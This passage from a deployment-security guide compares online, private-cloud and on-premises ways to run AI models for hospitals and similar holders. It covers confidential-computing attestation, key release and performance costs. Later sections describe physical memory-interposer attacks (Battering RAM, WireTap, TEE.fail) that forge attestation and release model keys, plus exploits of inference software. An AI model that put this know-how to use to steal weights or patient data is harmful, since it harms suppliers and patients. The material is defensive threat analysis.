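| Closed weights on own servers | Holder's administrators | Holder; vendors with remote access | Holder, with new model versions from the supplier | Weights and data |
| Open weights on own servers | Everyone | Holder; vendors with remote access | Holder | Data and any fine-tuned adapter |

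### Online services and private cloud accounts

An online service is the least work for a small security team, because the supplier installs the updates and the organisation has no weights that could be stolen. But the supplier receives everything staff type, and how long it keeps this can depend on the model. OpenMetal, which rents out private servers, says Anthropic normally keeps data from programs that connect to its models for seven days. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would store all queries and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days to detect cyberattacks, according to it-daily's *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data*. A hospital that only drafts letters might therefore have its data stored for less time if it chose a less capable model.

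A private cloud account doesn't necessarily keep data from the model's supplier. Google Cloud offers Anthropic's Claude models on servers in a chosen region and advertises compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. After customers complained about the 30-day rule, Anthropic planned an option that stores the conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic still runs the detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the option will cover purchases through cloud providers as well as direct ones. This suggests the 30-day rule also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider, so a hospital should read both the provider's terms and Anthropic's.

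The holder also has to set up the account correctly, since wrong settings were among the most common causes of the AI-related breaches in IBM's study. A holder that rents a cloud GPU and installs an open-weight model on it has the added work of updating that software.

European holders may worry more about depending on an American company than about break-ins. Google plans to offer its Gemini models on Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud service that local partners operate. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the partners could keep the service running for 12 months without a connection to Google, and that customers can keep the main encryption keys outside Google's systems. Google had not announced a launch date as of November 2026.

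### Gemini in a sealed appliance

Until 2025, an organization that wanted to use a leading closed model generally had to send its data to someone else's servers. In April of that year, Google announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, its hardware and software for customers' own sites. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) offered it to organizations whose only option had been open models. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first leading closed model that customers could run on-premises. The air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, became generally available that August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's list of early adopters includes Singaporean government agencies and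 the Japanese telecom company KDDI, but no hospitals.

A smaller version followed in April 2026, when Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering a preview of Gemini on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that customers can put the server in their own building and disconnect it from the internet. Cirrascale's press release (2026) also offers an air-gapped version but mostly describes running Gemini in the company's data centers, so a hospital that must keep its records on site should get the server's location in writing.

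The weights on this server reportedly exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without electricity. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat. He said that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, and that the machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. User sessions also disappear when they end, unless the customer chooses to save them.

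Driggers is the only source for the claim about memory, which appears in neither Cirrascale's press release nor Google Cloud's documentation for a similar one-server product. Google Cloud's documentation lists six 15.36-terabyte drives for the data of the protected virtual machines that run the model, but does not specify whether this data includes the weights.

Driggers' description also makes it hard to take the claim literally. If a disconnected server kept no copy of the weights on a drive, someone would have to reload them after every power cut, but the only reason he gives for connecting to Google is to load a new version. The most likely explanation is that an encrypted copy stays on the drives and only the readable copy in memory disappears. A thief who stole the server would have the encrypted weights, and whether the thief could read them would depend on where the key is kept. A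 buyer should ask Cirrascale about this and about how long the service takes to return after a power cut.

Google's own one-server product needs a constant internet connection, according to Google Cloud. It uses the connection for attestation, the signed evidence that its hardware and software are the approved ones. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns. A hospital that cuts its internet connection to contain a ransomware attack would lose the model half an hour later, even though the server is on site. A hospital that needs the model in an emergency should insist on the disconnected version.

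The connected version also needs firewall openings to Google. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists one for a "recitation check service", which presumably checks whether answers repeat existing texts. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can keep all their data on their premises, so a hospital should ask what this check sends out.

The site has to support a server that weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts. It also needs an internet connection of at least 1 gigabit per second and a 100-gigabit port on the local network, and a Google technician has to visit. Running the server at full power all year would use about 96,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $14,500 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling. Google manages the software, but the customer has to buy and maintain the hardware.

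On-premises customers don't necessarily get Google's best or newest model, although Driggers calls the Cirrascale version "full blown Gemini". The documentation for Google's one-server product lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line. In April 2026, Google Cloud announced previews of newer Flash models for connected sites. Air-gapped customers had general access to Gemini 3.5 Flash by October 30 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*). Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*).

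Updating Cirrascale's server requires a temporary private connection to Google. For customers that can never allow one, Cirrascale erases the server, takes it away and delivers another with the new model.

Neither Cirrascale nor VentureBeat gives a price. Customers can pay per user, per token or a flat fee per server, and must take at least one whole server. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a single license per server for Gemini on Dell hardware, also without a price. The hardware alone probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. Driggers expects banks and other financial firms to be the main customers, and also mentions drug discovery, medical data and public research. Cirrascale's product page adds defense and higher education. A large university hospital could plausibly be a customer, but a hospital with two IT staff probably couldn't justify the cost.

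### Which other suppliers allow on-premises copies

Anthropic doesn't appear to let customers run Claude on their own hardware. Its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes a choice of region and access through the major cloud platforms. In July 2026, OpenMetal listed four ways to keep more of a Claude system in-house, but none puts the model itself on the customer's machines. OpenMetal sells servers for the rest of such a system, but it would also have a strong reason to advertise an on-premises Claude if one existed.

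In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Dell. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* describes connecting OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to data that customers store on Dell systems. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, reports that the companies are also exploring links to ChatGPT Enterprise and "other API-based solutions", meaning services that programs reach over a network. None of this involves giving customers a copy of OpenAI's closed weights, although a Dell executive described the partnership as deploying AI within customers' premises. In October, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud, which gives holders another private cloud account to choose from.

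Dell announced in May that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, would make its business platform, including its latest models, available on-premises. Dell is also expanding its work with Mistral to run Mistral's models on customers' hardware. The announcement mentions confidential computing for Gemini but not for SpaceXAI's models. A hospital offered these models should ask whether its own administrators could read the weights, because if they could, the hospital would have to keep the weights secure itself.

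### Many small targets or one large one

An institution that keeps its data on site usually needs a copy of the model there too. If the weights are closed and only ordinary security protects them, the supplier's risk grows with every copy, as in the earlier estimate for 200 hospitals. A supplier that runs the model as an online service can keep the weights at a few well-guarded sites.

But an online service collects data from all its customers, which makes it a more attractive target. If a supplier keeps 30 days of conversations on its own systems, one break-in could expose a month of work at every hospital it serves. The attack on Change Healthcare is a precedent.

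Suppose 200 hospitals store their AI conversations on-premises, and each has a 3 percent chance a year of a break-in that exposes those conversations. On average, six hospitals would be exposed each year. If all 200 used a central service with a 1 percent chance a year of a breach that exposes everyone's conversations, the average would be two a year, though in practice many years would pass without a breach and then all 200 would be exposed at once. The central service looks better on average, but that depends on the assumed 1 percent, and a target this valuable attracts more capable attackers.

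This comparison leaves out the patient records, which often stay in the hospital whichever model it uses. If the hospital's own systems have a 3 percent chance of a break-in and it also sends data to a service with an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them exposes patient data rises to about 4 percent. An AI server in the building might add less than that extra percentage point if it is up to date and can't be reached from the internet, because an intruder who got to it could often have reached the records anyway. It could easily add more if the hospital neglects its updates or leaves it open to the internet.

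The cloud is the better choice for a hospital that already keeps its records with an outside company. Using a model that the same company hosts adds little risk because no new organization receives the data, whereas a server in the building gives attackers a new target.

Open weights don't need to be kept secret, which leaves the holder's data to protect. Protecting both is hardest when a holder needs a closed model and can't let its data leave. Sealed appliances are meant for this case, but the supplier has to rely on the hardware to protect the weights, and a flaw in one appliance would probably be present in all of them. When the model stays with the supplier, the risk is instead that customers' data collects in one place. Anthropic's plan to let customers store their own logs would reduce that risk without sending out any weights.

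### A procedure for choosing

A holder can usually reach a decision by answering these questions in order:

1. Does a law or contract actually forbid sending this data to an outside company? If not, start with an online service or a private cloud account.
2. Does a public model do the job well enough on the holder's own test cases? If so, avoid accepting closed weights on-premises.
3. Who will install updates, and who does it when that person is away? If nobody can, rule out servers that the holder manages itself.
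4. What must still work when the internet is down? If the answer includes the model, rule out online services and appliances that need a constant connection.
5. If the data can't leave and only a closed model will do, can the holder afford a sealed appliance? If not, it should postpone the project or choose a less demanding task.

A rural hospital with two IT staff might want help drafting discharge letters. HIPAA lets it use an outside service that signs the required privacy contract. An open-weight model would probably write good enough letters, but the two staff have no time to look after another server. The hospital should therefore use an online service, preferably from the company that already hosts its medical records. If it keeps the records itself, it should choose the service that stores conversations for the shortest time. Doctors can write the letters themselves during an outage.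 If a contract forbade outside processing, the hospital could pay a local firm to maintain an open-weight model in the building, but that firm's remote access would need protection too.

The university laboratory with a potentially dangerous biological design model has fewer choices. It made the weights itself, so no supplier's online service offers the model, and a sealed Gemini appliance runs only Gemini. The laboratory can't reach SL3 on its own machines. A private cloud account is better if researchers can send requests to the model but can't download it, and if the university's central security team controls the administrator accounts. These controls alone don't bring the account to SL3, because someone with an administrator's login could still copy the weights. The laboratory could also look for a shared public computing service or a managed data center. Cirrascale's government division,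 for example, offers universities space for their servers and staff to run them. The researchers can still use an ordinary online service to write grant applications.

A 20-person engineering firm with no security staff can do most of its work with an online service on business terms. If one client forbids the firm to share its drawings with any third party, the firm should ask whether the client would accept a private cloud account. If the client refuses, the firm should run an open-weight model for that project on one workstation with no internet connection. One graphics card can be enough. Helix, which sells AI servers, runs a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on each of the eight cards in its machine.

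If a second client made the same demand, the firm would need to keep the two clients' files apart. Synacktiv, a security company that built its own AI server, gave each team its own GPU to prevent leaks between teams. A second workstation would prevent leaks between the engineering firm's clients, and an employee could erase each workstation when its project ends.

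## Running closed weights on the customer's own hardware

A supplier can install a closed model on a hospital's own server without letting the hospital's administrators read the weights. The supplier sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only after checking signed evidence that the server runs approved software on approved hardware. NVIDIA describes such a design in detail in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that use the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Dell's announcement about SpaceXAI's models had left unclear whether they did.

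The design runs the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real server. A confidential virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment, so the server's administrators can't read its memory. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel support this. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a confidential mode, but it works only with a confidential virtual machine, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.

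### How the weights reach the server

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events. If the supplier of the X-ray model followed it at the 300-bed hospital, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The supplier builds and signs a disk image containing the operating system and the software that runs the model. It encrypts the weights and ships everything to the hospital.
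2. The supplier loads the decryption key onto a key server, with a policy listing the hardware and software that may receive it.
3. The hospital's IT staff set up the server, switch the GPU to confidential mode and start the virtual machine from the supplier's image.
4. The hardware measures what it has started, which means calculating a fingerprint of the software. Changing a single byte would change the fingerprint.
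5. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a new random number. The virtual machine returns its fingerprints and signed reports from the processor and the GPU, all tied to that number. This is the attestation.
6. The verifier compares the attestation with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, altered software, revoked certificates and a GPU in the wrong mode.
7. The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key over an encrypted connection.
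8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts reading X-rays.
9. The supplier later replaces the key when it issues a new version, or withdraws it.

The random number stops an attacker from recording a valid attestation and replaying it from another machine. The GPU's signature is hard to forge because it is made with a private key that NVIDIA builds into the chip during manufacture. No software can read that key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

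The model key also has to reach the right machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes one way to ensure this. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key server encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the machine that passed the check can decrypt it.

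Once the weights are on the GPU, they are no longer encrypted. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) explain that the hardware encrypts the processor's memory and the link to the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory. Protecting the weights there depends on preventing anyone else from accessing that memory.

Withdrawing the key doesn't necessarily stop a model that is already running. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the withdrawal may take effect only at the next restart. A supplier that wants to stop a model sooner has to make the software check for permission at regular intervals. The hospital should check in the contract whether the software does this, because it would let the supplier shut down a clinical system.

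### What each party controls

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several roles so that no party has to trust another completely. The hospital may fill two of these roles, data owner and server operator.

| Party | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Weights, contents of the disk image, key-release policy | The hospital's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
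| Data owner | Which data go in, where answers go, what the logs keep | Readable weights and model keys |
| Server operator | Hardware, firmware, network, starting the virtual machine | Readable weights, model keys, the running machine's memory |
| Provider of the confidential-computing software | Attestation software and its updates | Model keys in live use, unless it also runs the key service |
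| Key-release authority | Approved values, key server | Administration of the hospital's server |

The design protects against an administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory or attach a debugging tool to it, and against a thief who copies the disk, since the weights on it are encrypted. It doesn't protect against flaws in the software that runs the model, a corrupt administrator at the key service, or physical and side-channel attacks on the hardware. It also doesn't stop someone on the hospital's network from distilling the model.

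In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI reasonably concludes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds significant protection on top of other defenses.

The most worrying gap for the hospital is that the design doesn't protect it against a malicious disk image from the supplier. The supplier's software handles patients' X-rays in readable form, and hospital staff can't inspect it while it runs. NVIDIA writes that the supplier doesn't see the inputs or outputs, but this is true only if the software doesn't send them out. The hospital can use its firewall to limit the virtual machine to a few approved addresses. But if one of those addresses belongs to the supplier, an encrypted connection to it could carry patient data as well as key requests.

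### Stricter requirements for code and keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose closing this gap by letting every party inspect the source code of the software inside the protected environment. They reason that this software only loads and runs models, so it needn't contain any of the supplier's secrets. NVIDIA considers signed software and agreed network rules enough in most cases, but says a source review may be needed for high-assurance deployments. A hospital that sends identifiable patient records into the machine has good reason to ask for a source review.

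A supplier that builds the program alone could add something that isn't in the code the customer read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The hospital, or an auditor it pays, can then build the program and check that its fingerprint matches the supplier's. Some of the firmware underneath can't be checked this way. Census Labs' *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* tested attestation on servers with H100 GPUs and found that the basic protections worked, but that some of the measured firmware had no public source code. For that firmware, a matching fingerprint confirms that it is the expected version but not that it is safe.

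The location of the key server matters more to the supplier. In NVIDIA's procedure, the supplier loads its keys onto a key server on the hospital's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the keys, whoever controls the key server can technically decrypt the weights. An administrator who could edit the policy could approve their own virtual machine. The supplier can keep control of the policy and store the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that NVIDIA's design allows for. The supplier can also run the key server on its own premises, but then the hospital needs a working connection whenever the model restarts.

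An X-ray model hardly needs RAND's SL4 or SL5. For models that do, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key server effectively has to run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. They admit this is difficult to build.

They also warn that if a supplier fixes a flaw in its software by issuing a new image, but leaves the old image's fingerprint on the approved list, an attacker can start the old image, pass attestation and use the flaw to take the weights. In *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, NVIDIA tells suppliers to preserve the values needed to return to an earlier version. A supplier can safely keep these values on file if it removes any version with a known flaw from the approved list.

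### Hardware and staff

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a Dell server with two 64-core AMD processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with 96 gigabytes each. Fortanix supplies the attestation and key-management software. NVIDIA gives no price, but a server like this probably costs well over $100,000. The design also supports other GPUs, including the H100. A hospital that already owns an H100, as University Medicine Magdeburg does, may be able to use it if the processor in its server supports confidential virtual machines.

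A hospital using the Dell server apparently needs a model that fits into one GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory, because NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers only single-GPU operation on that server. The template also rules out splitting a GPU between several virtual machines. Larger models need GPUs that can encrypt the traffic between them, such as the B200.

The work requires skills that few small hospitals have. Someone has to configure the firmware, and the standard packages on Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, lack parts that the host server needs, though newer versions include them. According to NVIDIA, if the GPU isn't marked as ready after attestation, its driver fails to load and staff have to reset the whole virtual machine. Every update to the firmware or drivers needs testing and a new set of approved values.

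The hospital's four IT staff could probably manage the network, watch for error messages and restart the machine. They should leave the rest to the hardware vendor or a specialist firm. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* also assigns such companies a share of the responsibility for the server and its firmware. Since this protection mainly benefits the supplier, the hospital can reasonably ask the supplier to pay for that help.

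### How much slower the model runs

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed in confidential mode. In its own results for the large model Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, the loss ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. It averaged about 4 percent and was 2 percent or less in only two combinations. These losses are still small, but NVIDIA used software that its engineers had adapted to confidential mode.

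The measurements most relevant to a small hospital come from Anonym, a Mozilla company that doesn't sell GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on a single H100. Confidential mode reduced speed by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. They report 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. The first word of an answer also took 22 to 28 percent longer to appear.

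The companies behind the other two studies sell confidential AI services, so they have an interest in reporting small performance losses, but both also reported very large ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same machine. For real models, losses ranged from almost nothing to about 48 percent, depending mainly on how the software was set up and how long the answers were. The largest loss came from a setting that makes the processor send each instruction to the GPU separately.

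| Measured by | Hardware and software | Model and load | Loss of output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, adapted software | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
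| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

Software matters so much because confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. It slows communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra time for each instruction that the processor sends. In one test with standard software, producing the next token for a batch of eight requests took about 185 instructions:

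185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, so output fell by a third. Adapted software bundles many instructions into one and avoids making the processor wait for each token. Verma and Drean found the same pattern on B300 GPUs, where the delay between tokens grew by about 1 percent with adapted software but by 30 to more than 100 percent with a standard version of vLLM, a popular program for running models.

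Outside evidence therefore supports NVIDIA's figure, but only for recent GPUs with the right software. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on a single H100, which seems a sensible starting point until the hospital has tested its own model. If the server is idle for much of the day, staff would notice the lost capacity mainly in busy hours.

Confidential mode slows two other tasks more: training an adapter and loading weights onto the GPU. Training was 30 to 32 percent slower in Verma and Drean's tests, which matters if a hospital wants to fine-tune the supplier's model. At the slowest loading rate that Asad and Grunseid report, 3.5 gigabytes per second, a 180-gigabyte model takes about 51 seconds to load instead of 3.5 seconds. That is acceptable after a restart but a nuisance for a hospital that switches between several models on one GPU all day.

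### Tests a buyer or auditor should ask to see

A working model shows only that the key arrived. To know that the protection works, a buyer needs to see the key server refuse a key when it should. These tests follow NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*:

| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Start the approved machine with a harmless test key | Key arrives, but only after attestation succeeds | Verifier's decision and key server's log |
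| Alter the disk image | No key | Refusal naming the changed fingerprint |
| Change a launch setting, such as the number of processors | No key | Refusal naming the changed value |
| Turn off the GPU's confidential mode | No key | Error naming the GPU's state |
| Use expired attestation data | Attestation fails | Verifier's error |
| Disconnect the key server and restart | Model stays off | Clear error with a request number |
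| Disable the model key and restart | Model stays off | Refusal naming the key and policy version |
| Try to log in to the machine or copy its memory | Attempt fails and exposes no weights or patient data | Record of the blocked attempt |
| Replace the model key | New key works; retired key doesn't | New approved values and audit record |

The first test is needed because a system that refused every request would pass most of the others. An auditor should watch at least one refusal live and check that the logs of the other refusals are recent, since an update to the verifier or key server can change the result.

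Warnings from Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two more checks. The supplier should try to start a retired version of its software and show that the key server refuses it. The supplier should also list everyone who can edit the key-release policy, because any of them could approve an unsafe machine.

Most of these tests protect the supplier. To protect its patients, the hospital should send the model invented patient records and compare the firewall's log with the list of approved addresses. It should also check how much data left the machine. A few kilobytes sent to a key server are normal, but several megabytes after each X-ray would need explaining.

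### When the key server refuses or fails

If the key server fails while the model is running, the model can normally continue, since the weights are already in memory. But if the AI server restarts before the key server is back, NVIDIA's design keeps the model off. After a power cut that hits both servers, staff need to start the key server first.

An update is a more likely problem. If the hospital installs an urgent firmware fix on a Friday night, the server's fingerprint changes and the key server won't release the key. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows staff to restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but this gives them no access to the keys. The key server will release the key again only after someone reviews, approves and registers the new fingerprint. If the supplier's staff do that only on weekdays, the model stays off until Monday.

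The hospital can reduce this risk by asking the supplier to approve updates before the hospital installs them, and by writing a weekend response time into the contract. A second key server helps against hardware failures but not against a refusal, since both servers would apply the same policy.

Clinical staff also need a way to work without the model. Radiologists can read X-rays unaided, but if the model normally moves urgent cases to the top of the list, someone has to do that by hand when it is unavailable, and the department should practice this. A hospital shouldn't rely on a closed model under these terms for anything it couldn't go a weekend without.

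### Keys and revocation at a disconnected site

A site with no outside connection needs its own key server and verifier, and local copies of the data they use. Even an on-site verifier normally contacts two NVIDIA online services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. One provides the approved values for the GPU's firmware, and the other reports whether a certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA tells disconnected sites to store the approved values in advance. Someone then has to bring in fresh data regularly, for instance on a signed drive.

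The delay makes revocation slow. If new data arrive every 30 days, the site may take up to 30 days to learn that a certificate or software version is no longer safe. If attestation happens only at startup, and the server also restarts only every 30 days, the unsafe version could run for almost 60 days. Restarting the server after each delivery cuts this to about 30 days.

The supplier can't remotely withdraw a key from a disconnected site, and a dishonest administrator could choose not to load a revocation delivered on a drive. It is better to have each approval expire unless the supplier renews it, so that the model can't restart after a renewal fails to arrive and the approval runs out. This works only if administrators can't set back the key server's clock. A late courier could also take a clinical system out of service, so each approval should last somewhat longer than the time between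 deliveries. With monthly deliveries, a 45-day approval would leave two weeks to sort out a problem.

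## How hardware protection fails and what to add

The confidential-computing design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels, flawed software or a corrupt key administrator. Side channels are signals, such as timing or memory traffic, that reveal what a processor is doing.

Physical attacks matter more at a hospital than in a large cloud. A cloud company keeps its servers in buildings that few people may enter, and a technician there usually doesn't know which machine runs which customer's model. A hospital's AI server may be in a converted storeroom that IT staff, electricians and cleaners all have keys to. The hospital also owns the server, so its administrators can open the case at any time.

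### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the device can observe or redirect the encrypted traffic.

The Battering RAM attack uses a device that behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects the processor's memory requests to addresses the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). A check at startup would therefore find nothing wrong. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. The attack works despite the fixes that Intel and AMD made after the team's earlier attack, BadRAM.

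WireTap and TEE.fail, by overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observe the traffic. They work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who has seen the results for known values can build a dictionary and use it to identify those values later. Intel's earlier technology for PCs avoided this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that switching to deterministic encryption helped raise the amount of memory that could be encrypted from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

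A dictionary works best for data with few possible values, so copying 180 gigabytes of weights this way is probably impractical. An encryption key is far smaller, and a thief who has the right key can decrypt the weights.

| Attack | Memory type | Processors affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel servers with SGX, AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Up to about $1,000 |
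| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 |

Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments. A hospital that buys a server today has to worry mainly about TEE.fail, because it attacks DDR5, the newer type of memory. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts.

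All three attacks require someone to open the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's core. A hospital's administrators already control the operating system, so they would need only the hardware, the skill and a few minutes alone with the machine.

### What forged attestation does to key release

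Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail on an Intel processor with all its security updates and extracted the key its attestations depend on. The key let them sign false evidence that unprotected software was running inside a trusted execution environment. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU programs without any protection.

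This would defeat the key-release process for the X-ray model. A dishonest administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine, forge evidence that it was the approved one, with a signature that passes verification, and receive the key to the weights. The attacker might not need the hospital's server, since a signing key extracted from another processor of the same type would work unless the key server accepts only particular machines.

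The result for AMD, whose processors are in the Dell server that NVIDIA describes, was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from a widely used encryption library running in a confidential virtual machine, even though the processor had a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's own software. Someone who can do this may also be able to extract a model key, depending on how the supplier's software handles that key.

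### How the chipmakers replied

Intel and AMD both responded that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. AMD adds in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel keeps its earlier position on such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel also indicated to the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption of current processors with an update, and the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

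NVIDIA has been less consistent. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail became public, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks that use devices placed on memory connections. It excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. NVIDIA's newer deployment guide excludes physical attacks altogether. A device that costs under $1,000 is hard to describe as sophisticated, so buyers should go by the newer guide.

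Schneier objects that this technology is supposed to guard against exactly the people who have physical access. The chipmakers have a reasonable answer for cloud customers, whose provider guards the building, and Keysight (2025) notes that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks. But that answer doesn't help the supplier of the X-ray model, because the hospital guards the building and its staff are among the people the supplier wants to protect the weights from.

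### The GPU's part of the protection

The attacks on memory target the main processor, but the weights are on the GPU most of the time. Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Much of the system is secret, so they pieced together how it works from patents and from the communication between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

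Gu and colleagues' findings about the connection between processor and GPU are fairly reassuring. The two set up 44 keys to protect the data that passes between them, and a filter hides 99.78 percent of the GPU's control registers, the settings software uses to control the chip. Most of the data stays encrypted, but some details about the messages remain visible, including timing and information about the queues of commands. These might show a hospital administrator how busy the model is, which is far less sensitive than its weights. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

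The GPU's protection also depends on the processor's, which is a more serious limitation. The confidential virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore get around the GPU's protection, however well NVIDIA designed it.

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but reading them there is difficult. The H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who opened the package to probe it would run a high risk of destroying it. The RTX PRO 6000 cards in the Dell server have separate memory chips on the circuit board, which are easier to reach, though tapping such fast connections would still be very hard. A supplier choosing these cards should ask NVIDIA how it protects that memory.

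### Attacks that need no access to the server room

Software that passes attestation can still have flaws. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this risk for AI programs in protected containers. Someone on the hospital's network could exploit such a flaw by sending the X-ray model a specially prepared file that makes the software reveal weights or another patient's image. The supplier can reduce this risk by keeping the software small and updating it quickly. The hospital can help by letting only the radiology system send requests to the model.

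The supplier should guard against a corrupt or careless key administrator by requiring two people, each logged in with a hardware security key, to approve every change to the key-release policy. Otherwise a single stolen password could undo the protection at every hospital that uses the same key service.

### Which attackers confidential computing still stops

The table uses RAND's classes of attacker to give a rough judgment for a hospital that has set up the system correctly and keeps it updated.

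| Attacker | Working over the network | Able to open the server |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Stopped | Probably stopped, by lack of skill |
| Professional looking for easy targets | Almost always stopped | Probably stopped, since a visit takes too much effort |
| Criminal gang | Usually stopped, unless it finds a flaw in the software | Not reliably stopped |
| Insider | Usually stopped, even with an administrator's password | Not reliably stopped |
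| State hackers | Slowed down | Not stopped |

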